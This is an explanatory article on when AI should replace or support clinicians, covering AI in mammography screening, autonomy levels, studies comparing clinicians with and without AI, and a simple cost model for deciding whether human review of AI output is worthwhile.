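# Should AI replace or support the clinician? How values and practical constraints decide who does a health task

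## What does it mean for an AI to replace or to support a clinician?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now do some health work that used to need a clinician, meaning a doctor, nurse, pharmacist or other professional who treats patients. They flag suspicious areas on scans, draft replies to patients and, in a few places, renew prescriptions. An AI *replaces* the clinician when its output takes effect in a case without a clinician deciding that case. It *supports* the clinician when it informs, drafts or recommends, and a clinician decides each case. Real arrangements often mix the two, and the names people give them don't reliably show which is which.

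### Four ways to read a mammogram

A screening mammogram is a breast X-ray of a woman who has no symptoms. Many European programs use double reading, in which two radiologists (doctors who specialize in medical images) separately examine each mammogram and decide whether to recall the woman for more tests. If they disagree, another reader or a joint discussion settles the decision, which is called arbitration. Yao and Chae (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening*, point out that double reading doubles the labor on examinations that are nearly all negative.

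*Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) reviews 13 studies of adding AI to screening. Together the studies cover about a million examinations, though most are simulations on past images. In the arrangement where AI has the smallest role, it marks suspicious areas, and the radiologists still read the images and make the decisions.

A second option is to let the AI sort the cases. It scores each examination for risk, and the score determines how many people read it. In the Swedish MASAI trial, at least one radiologist read every examination, and two read those with the highest scores. In other designs, the software clears the lowest-scoring examinations without a human reader. These made up between 20% and 70% of examinations, depending on the study. Some designs also let the AI recall the highest-scoring women directly.

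The AI can also replace one of the two readers, with a second specialist arbitrating if the AI and the radiologist disagree. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, tested this with a Google system on past mammograms from 50,000 women at two London centers, and had 22 readers do new arbitrations. A simpler version has no arbitrator and recalls any woman whom either the radiologist or the AI would recall.

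Finally, the AI can read alone. Four of the 13 studies included this as a benchmark, but Sossavi and colleagues left it out of their pooled results because it had no counterpart in clinical practice. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a 2026 review of work published from 2015 to 2025, concludes that the evidence supports AI as a second reader but not yet as an autonomous replacement for the radiologist.

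When the AI takes the second reader's place, it replaces a person and the program needs fewer readings from its staff, but a clinician still decides every case. *Cost Effectiveness Analysis of an AI-Assisted Breast Cancer Screening Programme in Singapore* describes the AI both as replacing one radiologist and as a supportive tool. Both descriptions are right, since the first refers to staffing and the second to decisions. The most exact word for this arrangement is *hybrid*, which means that a clinician and an AI both contribute to the decision on the same case. Sorting, although it sounds like clerical help, fully replaces the clinician for a woman whose images nobody opens.

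### Why the task and not the job

A clinician's job consists of many tasks, each a bounded piece of work with an input and a result. A radiologist who reads screening mammograms may also arbitrate disagreements, take biopsies under image guidance and explain results to patients. An AI's success at one of these tasks is little evidence that it can do the others. *Grounding Clinical AI Competency in Human Cognition Through the Clinical World Model* (Safavi-Naini, Meftah and colleagues, 2026) describes a clinical competence by eight features, including the condition, the care setting, the task and how much authority the AI has. These features can combine in billions of ways, and the paper argues that testing an AI in one combination gives minimal evidence about another.

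The billions of combinations prove little by themselves, because neighboring ones must have a good deal in common, but the worry behind the number is sound. Safavi-Naini and colleagues cite analyses in which fewer than 6% of radiology models kept their original performance when researchers tested them on outside data. Even a task as narrow as reading a mammogram includes cases the AI cannot handle. Warren and colleagues had to exclude 8.7% of their cases, for reasons such as breast implants or an unusual number of images, and in practice two people would still have to read those.

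Wu, Ziems and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Does AI Augment Work?* that AI should be evaluated across the whole workflow rather than on single tasks, because software that saves time on one step can create checking and repair work on another. The London data support this. With AI as second reader, the number of human readings halved, but the number of arbitrations rose by 53%. Anyone deciding whether to hand a task to AI therefore has to count the work this creates elsewhere. But a workflow is still made up of tasks, and somebody has to decide who does each one, so the objection changes what to count more than it changes the need to decide task by task.

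### Degrees of handing over

*From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, *Journal of Medical Internet Research*, November 2026) divides the range from an AI that displays information to one that runs a patient's treatment into five levels. The paper leaves open how well the scale works in practice, since nobody has yet tested whether different assessors would put the same tool at the same level. The last column gives familiar tools as examples of the levels.

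| Level | What the AI does | What the clinician does | A familiar tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| A0, informational support | Presents information | Interprets it and decides | A chart of a patient's blood results over time |
| A1, advisory decision support | Flags or recommends | Decides and carries out the action | Marks on a mammogram; a drug-interaction warning |
| A2, human-confirmed execution | Prepares an action ready for release | Approves each one first | A pre-filled set of orders awaiting a signature |
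| A3, bounded delegated action | Acts within set limits | Sets or monitors the limits | Automated screening of retinal photographs for diabetic eye disease |
| A4, adaptive autonomous management | Manages care over time and adapts as it goes | Oversees the system | Nothing in routine use fits squarely; insulin pumps that adjust doses from glucose readings come nearest |

At A1 the AI gives advice, and the patient's care does not change until a clinician writes an order. At A2 the AI also prepares the action, so the order is already written and the clinician can send it with one click. A mistake can then reach the patient if the clinician approves the order without checking it closely. Liu and Liu require explicit, informed approval of each case before release at this level.

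At A2 there is a *human in the loop*, who must approve each output before it takes effect. At A3 there is at most a *human on the loop*, who monitors the system and can intervene but does not approve each case. Support becomes replacement at this step, which can be very small in practice. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* describes inbox software that drafts replies to patients and, in some configurations, sends them, so changing one setting moves the same program from A2 to A3. Other writers draw the important line in the same place. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* also treats the move from advice to delegated execution as the critical transition, and *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* separates drafting a set of orders for approval from placing the orders autonomously. This agreement among people who design frameworks is not evidence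 about where patients come to harm.

A level applies to a particular task and action, so one product can operate at several levels. A mammography AI that clears low-risk examinations without a clinician reading them and marks suspicious areas on the rest is at A3 for the first group and A1 for the second. Jia, Evans and Porter (2025) argue for this kind of split, with criteria fixed beforehand, in *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare*. A rule under which the AI settles some cases and passes the others to a clinician is usually called *deferral*. Liu and Liu do not treat the highest level as the goal, and they think A1 or A2 may remain the right level for many tasks.

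The formal level can also differ from the actual one. A doctor who approves a hundred drafts without reading them is formally at A2, but the AI is deciding. Wu and colleagues hold that oversight is meaningful only if the reviewer has the competence, time, information and authority to overrule the system. Reviewers can err through *automation bias*, accepting an AI's output when it is wrong, or *automation neglect*, dismissing it when it is right. Over the years, clinicians can also lose an ability because the AI now does the work that kept it in practice, which is called *deskilling*.

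### Counting the errors

A screening test can be wrong in two ways, and a single accuracy figure hides the difference. *Sensitivity* is the share of people with the disease whom the test flags. *Specificity* is the share of people without it whom the test clears. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) gives both for the AI-supported arm of MASAI: 80.5% and 98.5%. Sossavi and colleagues put the usual number of cancers in a European program at about 50 per 10,000 examinations. Combining the figures gives this picture for 10,000 women:

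| | 50 women with cancer | 9,950 women without |
|---|---|---|
| Recalled | 40 (true positives) | 149 (false positives) |
| Cleared | 10 (false negatives) | 9,801 (true negatives) |

Only about one in five recalled women has cancer, even with a specificity of 98.5%, because the disease is rare among women who come for screening. Sensitivity also depends on which cancers count as missed. Warren and colleagues followed women for 39 months and included cancers that surfaced between screening rounds or at the next one. With those cancers included, reading with AI as second reader had a sensitivity of 49.2%. The same readings had a sensitivity of 92.3% when only the cancers caught at the original screening were counted. The sensitivities of two products are therefore comparable only if they are measured with the same definition of a missed cancer.

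Two further terms describe how well a clinician and an AI perform together. *Augmentation* means that the clinician does better with AI than alone. *Synergy* means that the pair does better than either would alone. An arrangement can easily achieve augmentation without synergy, if the AI alone would have done better than the pair.

### What can be measured and what has to be judged

The choice depends partly on operational factors: how long a task takes, who is available to do it, what it costs, how long patients wait, and what happens when the system fails. These can largely be measured. Warren and colleagues report that the UK has 30% fewer clinical radiologists than it needs and that the shortfall is forecast to reach 40% by 2028. Retired breast surgeon Liz O'Riordan, who has had breast cancer, told The Independent, in *AI-supported breast cancer screenings result in fewer aggressive cases*,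 that women in some parts of the country wait two to three weeks for a result. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) describes running an AI alongside normal screening in Aberdeen, where an old coding error kept the images of 4,992 women, 29% of the total, from reaching the AI. Two people were still reading every mammogram, so no one went without a reading. A clinic that had replaced its second readers with the AI would have needed a backup plan.

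Other considerations are value-based, and more data can inform them but not settle them. They include how much worse a missed cancer is than a false alarm, and who should answer for a mistake. Courts settle only the part of that second question that concerns *liability*, the legal duty to compensate for harm. Another consideration is what patients are owed, whatever the error rates. Afroogh, Varshney and D'Cruz (2025), in *A Task-Driven Human-AI Collaboration*, observe that patients may want a nurse's or doctor's human touch even where an AI diagnoses as well or better.

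Most real choices contain both kinds, and setting a threshold is an example. The Aberdeen system has four settings, from the most specific to the most sensitive. At the setting that de Vries and colleagues used live, it flagged 1,345 women whom the two human readers had not recalled. Clinicians looked again, recalled 55 of them and found 11 cancers. A stricter setting would have meant less extra reading and, going by the reported percentages, about ten fewer recalls, but it would have missed one of the 11 cancers. Which setting is better depends on how a clinic weighs staff time and the worry of a recall against finding one woman's cancer later. A clinic with a long backlog might reasonably weigh them differently from one without.

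Judgments of this kind also affect results that look purely statistical. Warren and colleagues tested whether reading with AI was "noninferior" to two human readers, meaning worse by no more than a margin they set in advance at 5%. AI did slightly better than the human pair, so the margin hardly mattered. But with 723 cancers in their data, a five-point drop in sensitivity would have meant missing cancer in about 36 more women, so choosing the margin was an ethical decision as well as a technical one. *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026) reports a Spanish trial of 31,301 women in which AI cleared the low-risk examinations without a radiologist reading them and helped two radiologists read the rest. This approach found more cancers than ordinary double reading, but recalls rose by 14.8% and failed the noninferiority test. Somebody still has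 to decide whether finding more cancers justifies the additional recalls.

### Who decides

Regulators first decide which products a company may sell and for what use. In the United States, federal agencies regulate products while states regulate the practice of medicine, which is how Utah could open its own pilots of AI prescribing, according to *who is responsible when the software acts* in the newsletter Penultimate. Within the law, the hospital or screening program has the widest choice, because it picks the product, the threshold and the level of autonomy. De Vries and colleagues modeled 17 ways of using a single AI in one screening service, and suggest that each site choose by its own priorities. *Clinical Artificial Intelligence Agents in Nephrology* makes the same case for kidney care, with separate rules for what runs automatically, what needs confirmation and what must be escalated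 to a person.

The clinician then accepts or overrules the output, or leaves the machine switched off. Medicare already pays for autonomous retinal screening, yet an ophthalmologist told Penultimate that the devices are rarely used. That is one person's impression, but it fits a general pattern, since permission and payment do not oblige anyone to hand over a task. Patients usually come last, and mostly they have a right to decline. In Aberdeen, 93 of 17,421 women opted out. The women and the staff who read their scans did have some earlier influence, because de Vries and colleagues drew on both groups' preferences when they designed the evaluation, and kept the AI in a supporting role.

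## Is a clinician using AI more accurate than the AI alone?

In *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, published in JAMA in August 2026, Emanuel, Baker-Butler and colleagues argue that once AI reliably outperforms physicians at a cognitive task, a physician who checks its work makes the care worse. Having an AI advise and a clinician decide looks cautious because each can catch the other's mistakes, which suggests that the pair should do at least as well as either would alone. The paper argues that this is often false.

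On present evidence, a clinician using AI usually does better than a clinician without it but worse than the AI alone on tasks where the AI is clearly ahead. Where clinicians are as good as the AI or better, a clinician using AI can do better than either alone. Nearly all of this evidence comes from written cases and short experiments, and very little of it measures whether patients recovered.

### The argument in JAMA

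The view being challenged, that AI should support physicians, is standard in American medicine. The American Medical Association (AMA) prefers the term "augmented intelligence" to stress that AI assists. The American College of Physicians, which represents internal medicine specialists, wants AI to support physicians' decisions, not replace them. In his book A Giant Leap, the physician Robert Wachter predicts that AI-aided physicians will provide the best care and that care from AI alone will be medicine's "economy class". The AMA's chief executive, John Whyte, told Axios in *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) that physicians have to be in the loop, and doubted that anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them in an emergency room. Part of the AMA's case is about human connection rather than accuracy, but Wachter's ranking is about the quality of care, so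 it conflicts directly with the JAMA essay.

Emanuel and his co-authors limit their claim to five cognitive tasks: getting the relevant information from a patient, listing the conditions that could explain it, choosing tests, prescribing treatment according to guidelines, and managing chronic disease.

1. Generative AI already matches or outperforms licensed physicians at these tasks.
2. The gap will probably widen, because AI is improving fast while physicians lose skills that they leave to it.
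3. When an AI is consistently better than a person working alone, it is also better than the person and the AI together.
4. A physician who stays in or on the loop to correct the AI's errors is therefore likely to add more errors than he or she removes.

They expect AI to be ready to work autonomously in "some, maybe many" workflows by 2030. They say the physician would do harm because of deskilling and *algorithm aversion*, the tendency to distrust and override an algorithm's advice even after hearing that it is more accurate. *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (Medical Economics, 2026) reports that about 75% of studies on the subject find this aversion, and that it is strongest among highly trained experts.

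The argument depends on its third step. Wachter could accept the first two, since a better AI might also make a better assistant. The argument uses chess as an example of how a program can go from assisting people to performing better without them. Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, and by 2017 programs playing alone had overtaken the best teams of a human and a program. But a chess program has complete information about the board, while a diagnostic AI has only the information people give it, so the analogy is weakest where the physician knows something that the AI lacks.

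Two of the four authors also have a financial interest in AI. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, an AI clinic company, and Vinod Khosla has invested in Curai and in OpenAI. These interests are a reason to check their evidence, but not to dismiss it.

### How good the AI is by itself

Much of the evidence that AI can outperform clinicians comes from simulated cases. Google's AMIE, a conversational diagnostic system, took part in 159 simulated consultations. Physician assessors rated 97% of AMIE's efforts to draw out the patient's complaint favorably, compared with 50% of the human doctors' efforts. In another study, OpenAI's o3 model ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while twenty internal medicine physicians did so in 15.9% of 302 of those cases. In a trial with real patients, people with type 2 diabetes reached their best insulin dose in a median of 15 days when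 a voice-based AI adjusted it, compared with more than 56 days under standard care. However, adjusting one drug toward a measurable target is a much narrower task than diagnosis.

Since the essay appeared, Microsoft has published stronger results for MAI-DxO, its "diagnostic orchestrator". The software simulates several doctors with different roles, who propose diagnoses and debate which question to ask or test to order next. It starts with a short description of the patient and has to request any other information. In a study published in *Science* in October 2026, it reached the right diagnosis in 83.2% of 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, against 36.1% for generalist physicians, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing*. On 325 emergency cases, the figures were 80.3% and 46.8%. The tests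 the AI chose would also have cost between a third and a half as much as those the physicians chose.

This comparison is fairer than Microsoft's 2025 version, which the JAMA essay relies on, because the physicians could look things up. In Microsoft's version, the AI was right about four times as often as the physicians, but Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) point out in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* that the researchers did not let those physicians use search engines or consult colleagues. In the new study, the AI was still more than twice as accurate as the physicians on the hard cases.

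Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis* describes the new study's own limits. The emergency cases came from admitted patients with an identifiable complaint and a final diagnosis, so they leave out many people who come to an emergency department. Clinicians reviewed 71 of the records and corrected the baseline diagnosis in 13, so some diagnoses in the remaining records may also be wrong. When the AI or a physician asked for a test result that was not in the record, the software supplying the information could make one up. These problems don't look large enough to explain a gap of more than 30 points, but they leave the size of the gap in a real emergency room unknown.

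Research on real patient records has found similar results. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) describes a study in which researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center tested an OpenAI reasoning model, partly on the records of patients the emergency department had already treated. Overall, the model matched and often outperformed the doctors. In one case, it correctly suggested that a history of lupus, an autoimmune disease that can inflame the heart, explained the patient's illness.

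In June 2026, the journal *Nature* published papers on two medical *agents*, programs that carry out a series of steps toward a goal. One was MIRA, from Jacob Kather and colleagues in Germany, and the other came from a team at Google. According to *Agentic AI Comes to Medicine* (Topol, 2026), both go well beyond helping with narrow tasks such as diagnosis.

There is contrary evidence, and Emanuel and his co-authors discuss some of it. A few studies since 2024 found that physicians did as well as AI or better, for example in diagnosing paroxysmal atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that comes and goes. A meta-analysis of 83 studies found no clear advantage for AI, but Emanuel and his co-authors set it aside because 80 of those studies used older versions of ChatGPT, according to epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026). They also make an exception for radiology,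 where they think physicians and AI work best together because AI alone has not reliably beaten radiologists. That fits the mammography evidence, which favors AI as a second reader.

So the first step is well supported for reasoning from a written record, and the trend favors it. It has much less support for live encounters, where someone first has to gather the information.

### What happens when researchers combine the two

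The third step needs studies that test the clinician alone, the AI alone and the two together on the same task. Results differ between studies, so researchers have used *meta-analyses* to combine many results into one average.

The studies measure different things, such as accuracy, speed or quality, so the analysts convert each result to a common unit, Hedges' *g*. This is the difference between two groups' average scores, divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely individual scores vary) and slightly reduced to correct for small samples. For example, if people with AI average 75.3 points on a test and unaided people average 70, with a standard deviation of 10, then *g* is 0.53. A negative *g* means that the first group did worse than the second.

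*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 comparisons of people, AI and the two together from 106 experiments, at least 20 of them in medicine, published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23). The pair beat both when people were better than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but fell well short of the AI when the AI was better than people (*g* = −0.54).

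The JAMA essay cites this result for its third step, and the result does support that step. But the experiments all appeared before the middle of 2023, and most used simpler systems than language models. If a review is out of date because it covers early versions of ChatGPT, then so is the review behind this result.

The same three researchers have since addressed that objection. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) describes a meta-analysis that AI agents update by searching for new papers, screening them, extracting the numbers and recomputing the averages. It covers only generative AI, and almost none of its studies appeared in the 2024 analysis. The run of October 26, 2026 included 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (*g* = −0.35). The 95% confidence interval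 for the second figure, roughly the range of averages compatible with the data, is −0.52 to −0.18, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included the AI working alone, and these may not be typical. The rest can't show whether the person added anything to the AI. The results also vary enormously, and the studies come from many fields besides medicine, so a hospital can't use the average to estimate the likely effect of its own system. The researchers checked samples of only 30 papers at each stage of the automated process, so the data probably contain some errors.

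Comparing the pair with the better partner is also a slightly harsh test, because analysts identify the better partner from the results, and luck sometimes makes one partner look better than it is. A clinic has to choose before it sees any results. Choosing afterward probably explains some of the shortfall, but it is hard to see how it could explain a *g* of −0.54.

Two other analyses cover only health care. Liu and colleagues (2025) pooled 52 studies of clinicians working with AI. According to the summary in *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*, AI generally improved clinicians' performance, but teams outperformed both the clinician alone and the AI alone less often than the researchers expected. Teams did better when clinicians considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when one handed the case to the other. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large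 language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, covered only language models and found just ten eligible studies. Clinicians with a model gained 4.88 percentage points on combined scores for diagnosis and management, but this estimate comes from two studies, and they estimate that the effect in a new setting could range from 32 points worse to 41 points better.

| Analysis | What it pooled | The pair against the person alone | The pair against the AI or the better partner |
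|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccaro and colleagues, 2024 | 106 experiments, all kinds of AI, many fields | Better (*g* = 0.64) | Worse than the better partner (*g* = −0.23) |
| Vaccaro and colleagues, 2026 | 420 papers, generative AI, many fields | Better (*g* = 0.53) | Worse than the better partner (*g* = −0.35) |
| Liu and colleagues, 2025 | 52 clinical studies | Generally better | Beat both partners less often than expected |
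| Wang and colleagues, 2026 | 10 clinical studies of language models | Slightly better, very uncertain | Not consistently better than the AI alone |

In the best-known result, GPT-4, a 2023 OpenAI model that is now long out of date, reached a median score of 92% for diagnostic reasoning when it worked alone, while physicians using it reached 76%. Because the physicians had access to the same model, the 16-point gap must come at least partly from what they asked it or what they did with its answers. A better model would not necessarily fix either problem.

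### When overruling the AI helps

Adding a clinician can make decisions less accurate than those of a good AI alone. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) works out the exact conditions under which the two together are more accurate than either alone in yes-or-no decisions, such as whether a lesion is present. It assumes at first that when the clinician and the AI agree, their shared answer is the final decision. The conditions then follow from simple counting.

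The pair's answer differs from the AI's only when the clinician overrules the AI. So the pair is more accurate than the AI alone exactly when the clinician's overrulings are right more often than wrong. Similarly, the pair is more accurate than the clinician alone exactly when the clinician's switches from their own first answer to the AI's are right more often than wrong. Synergy, meaning the pair is more accurate than either alone, requires both conditions. If the AI alone is more accurate than the clinician alone, the first condition guarantees the second.

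Suppose an AI is right in 95 of 100 cases. It makes only five errors, so at most five overrulings can be right. A clinician who overrules it ten times or more therefore cannot improve on it, however skilled, but one who overrules it twice, each time for a good reason, can. In the psychologist Paul Meehl's classic example of a good reason, a formula predicts that a man will go to the movies tonight, but an observer knows that he has just broken his leg. Campagner and his colleagues call errors that a person can spot in this way "broken leg" cases. To improve on the AI, Wachter's AI-aided physician must therefore overrule it rarely and for reasons of this kind. That gets harder as the AI's errors get rarer, because people who check a system that is usually right tend to miss its mistakes.

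An experiment in the 2024 meta-analysis shows how much the result depends on the person's own ability. People used the same interface and an equally accurate AI for different tasks. When identifying bird species in photographs, the AI was right 73% of the time, people alone 81%, and the two together 90%. When spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people alone were right only 55% of the time, and the two together 69%. The analysts suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves, which would explain why the pair outperformed the AI alone only where people were strong.

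Campagner and colleagues looked for their conditions in seven clinical studies. In all of them clinicians first gave their own answer, then saw the AI's answer, then decided. Synergy appeared in three. In those three the clinicians alone were at least slightly more accurate than the AI, and in the other four the AI was more accurate. That is the same split as in the 2024 meta-analysis. The published counts make it possible to see what went right and wrong in two of the studies:

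| | Knee MRI scans | Videos of colorectal lesions |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of clinicians alone | 76% | 77% |
| Accuracy of the AI alone | 80% | 73% |
| Accuracy of clinicians with the AI | 77% | 80% |
| Clinician disagreed with the AI and kept to the first answer | 202 right, 238 wrong | 954 right, 251 wrong |
| Clinician disagreed with the AI and switched to its answer | 46 right, 21 wrong | 827 right, 540 wrong |

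The counts from the four failures suggest that clinicians overruled the AI too often. In the knee study, the radiologists kept their own answer in 440 of 507 disagreements, and they were wrong more often than right when they did. In the other three, clinicians also mostly stuck to their first answer and were mostly wrong to do so. The paper calls this pattern a "dominance trap" and suggests that a strong AI can wear down the clinician's willingness to correct it, but the pattern is closer to the algorithm aversion that Emanuel and his co-authors describe. All four failures involved a simulated AI rather than a working product, however, and clinicians may treat a tool they use every day differently.

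### Could clinicians learn to do it better?

The experiments may also underestimate how well a practiced team can do. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) checked whether participants in the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis had a chance to learn. The typical study was a single session of about 30 cases with no practice. Only ten of the 74 papers told participants which answers were correct, so participants in the others had no way to find out when the AI was reliable.

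When participants got feedback, the human-AI pair tended to do slightly better than the better of the two working alone (*g* = 0.12). Without feedback, it tended to do slightly worse (*g* = −0.17). Neither figure is clearly different from zero. The contrast was stronger in studies where the AI explained its answers (*g* = 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without). A plausible reading is that an explanation helps only people who can find out whether to believe it. But no study in the set compared feedback with no feedback directly, and the authors call for experiments before anyone draws causal conclusions.

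Medicine is also a hard place to learn in this way. People learn best from quick, accurate feedback, and screening doesn't provide it for the errors that matter most. A radiologist hears within weeks that a woman recalled for tests was healthy, but a missed cancer may not surface for years, and even then no one may connect it to the original images. Learning may also achieve less than defenders of the physician hope. In the three studies with enough detail to follow people case by case, Berger and colleagues found that participants learned to go along with the better-performing AI, at least when they had informative signals. A clinician who learns to do this will get closer to the AI's accuracy but won't exceed it.

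In nearly all the experiments from 2020 to 2023, a person saw the AI's advice and then made the final decision. Collecting independent judgments from humans and AIs and combining them by a rule, such as a vote, looks more promising. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study in which groups of several humans and several AIs gave the most reliable diagnoses, because humans and AIs make systematically different errors. The cases were written vignettes, and few clinics could ask several doctors about each patient. But mammography programs already do something similar when an AI replaces the second reader.

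Clinicians and AI can also divide the work. In the self-updating meta-analysis, synergy was greater where people and AI handled different parts of a task. This too is only a correlation, and the 2024 analysis found just three experiments that had fixed such a division beforehand. Still, it points to a weakness in the JAMA dispute, where both sides mostly compare an AI that answers the whole question with a physician who reviews the AI's whole answer. For many tasks, having the physician review the whole answer may be the worst way to combine the two.

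### Accuracy and patients' health

Even if one arrangement were clearly more accurate, it might not be better for patients. Sumant Ranji, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco, raises this objection to the JAMA essay in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD, on "Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians"*. He recalls that hospitals spent decades improving measurable processes, such as following a guideline, and often found that patients did no better. Correct diagnoses on test cases are also a process measure. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies published up to October 2025, found that researchers usually measure short-term task performance and seldom measure patient outcomes.

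Ranji's main example is a trial in Kenya, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026). It took place in 16 clinics run by Penda Health, where clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma, provide most of the care. The researchers randomly assigned 103 officers to use the clinics' electronic records with or without AI Consult, a language model that comments on the officer's notes during the visit. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients and followed them for 14 days. The model cost about four US cents per patient.

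In a sample of 2,000 visits reviewed by experts, the officers' odds of making an appropriate diagnosis were 74% higher with the AI, and their odds of choosing an appropriate treatment plan were 71% higher. Patients' outcomes did not clearly change. Treatment failed in 2.2% of patients with the AI and 2.0% without it. These rates need adjusting because some clinics contributed far more patients to one group than to the other. After adjustment for the clinic and the officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the AI, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The result is therefore compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

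This is weaker evidence against the AI than it may seem, because few patients got worse in either group, and detecting a modest effect on deaths and hospital admissions would have taken more than 100,000 patients. An earlier study of a nearly identical tool in the same clinics, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, but it too measured the quality of care rather than recovery. Most people who visit a primary care clinic with a fever or a cough get better whatever the diagnosis, so better diagnosis can change the outcome for relatively few of them.

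The trial also doesn't support Wachter against Emanuel. It tested the arrangement the AMA recommends, in which the AI advises and a clinician decides, and that arrangement did not reduce treatment failures. No group of patients received care from the AI alone. One of the trial's side findings favors the JAMA argument. Experts reviewed 1,000 cases in which the AI had raised its most serious alert. They rated the advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 92% of cases, and as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 4%. The officers followed it fully in only 20% of cases and partly in 57%, and the experts considered the officers' response unjustified in 72%. If those ratings are right, much of the AI's potential benefit was lost because the officers often didn't fully follow its advice.

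Following the advice more often might have prevented more treatment failures, or it might have changed nothing for patients who were going to recover anyway. Only a trial with an AI-alone group could show which is true. Microsoft's next study is a partial step toward such a trial. Patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston will talk to MAI-DxO directly, and researchers will compare its assessments with those of independent physicians.

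## When is a human check worth its cost?

A clinician improves on an AI only by overruling it correctly more often than incorrectly. This condition, from Campagner and colleagues, treats all mistakes as equally bad and ignores the clinician's time. A clinic deciding whether to keep a human check has to account for both the harm from each kind of mistake and the time the check takes. Missing a cancer is usually worse than recalling a healthy woman, and a radiologist who spends the morning checking AI output isn't doing other work. Including harm and time in the comparison gives a simple test of whether the check is worthwhile.

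### The calculation

The test needs six quantities:

- *e*, the AI's error rate
- *c*, the share of the AI's errors that the reviewer catches and corrects
- *w*, the share of the AI's correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly overturns
- *H*₁, the harm of an AI error that nobody corrects
- *H*₂, the harm of a mistake that the reviewer introduces
- *T*, the cost of the reviewer's time on one case

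In any one case, the reviewer has a chance of *e* × *c* of correcting an error and a chance of (1 − *e*) × *w* of introducing one. Review therefore pays when

*H*₁ × *e* × *c* > *H*₂ × (1 − *e*) × *w* + *T*

The left side is the harm that review prevents in an average case, and the right side is the harm it causes plus the time it takes.

In an invented example, a reviewer catches half of the AI's errors (*c* = 0.5) and wrongly overturns 1% of its correct outputs (*w* = 0.01). The example treats both kinds of mistake as equally harmful and ignores the reviewer's time. If the AI is wrong in 10% of cases, then in 100 cases the reviewer corrects 5 errors and spoils 0.9 correct outputs, leaving 4.1 fewer errors. If the AI is wrong in 2% of cases, the reviewer corrects 1 error and spoils 0.98 correct outputs, leaving only 0.02 fewer errors. The benefit shrinks because the same reviewer has fewer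 errors to correct and more correct outputs to spoil. Review breaks even when the AI's error rate is *w* / (*w* + *c*), here just under 2%. Below that rate, it adds more errors than it removes.

Counts from the seven clinical studies that Campagner and colleagues analyzed imply that clinicians ended up with the wrong answer in 5% to 20% of the cases that the AI had got right, so a reviewer who overturns only 1% of correct outputs does better than they did. In the knee MRI study, radiologists reached the right answer in 66% of the cases that the AI got wrong, but they reached the wrong answer in 20% of the cases it got right, and accuracy fell. Endoscopists judging colorectal lesions corrected only 42% of the AI's errors, but they got just 5.5% of its correct cases wrong, and accuracy rose. A reviewer who catches fewer errors can therefore be more useful if they also overturn fewer correct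 answers. The AIs in these studies were right only 70% to 83% of the time, and clinicians might well overrule a better system less often.

### What the harms are worth

Comparing harm with time requires a common unit, such as the minutes of clinician time a clinic would spend to prevent one mistake. The numbers in this table are also invented. A reviewer's mistake counts as 100 minutes, each review takes three minutes, and the reviewer catches the same share of errors and spoils the same share of correct answers as before.

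| AI's error rate | Harm of one AI error | Net harm prevented per 100 cases | Time spent per 100 cases | Does review pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 minutes | 410 minutes | 300 minutes | Yes |
| 2% | 100 minutes | 2 minutes | 300 minutes | No |
| 2% | 300 minutes | 202 minutes | 300 minutes | No |
| 2% | 1,000 minutes | 902 minutes | 300 minutes | Yes |

The last two rows have the same AI, the same reviewer and the same three minutes. They differ only in the harm assigned to an AI error, which is a value judgment. Suppose the manager of a clinic with a long backlog thinks a missed disease is three times as bad as a needless follow-up, while a colleague who treats patients diagnosed too late thinks it is ten times as bad. The break-even point is about four times, so the manager drops the review and the colleague keeps it, though neither has misread the evidence. More research could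 improve the estimates of *e*, *c* and *w*, but it couldn't show that three is a better answer than ten.

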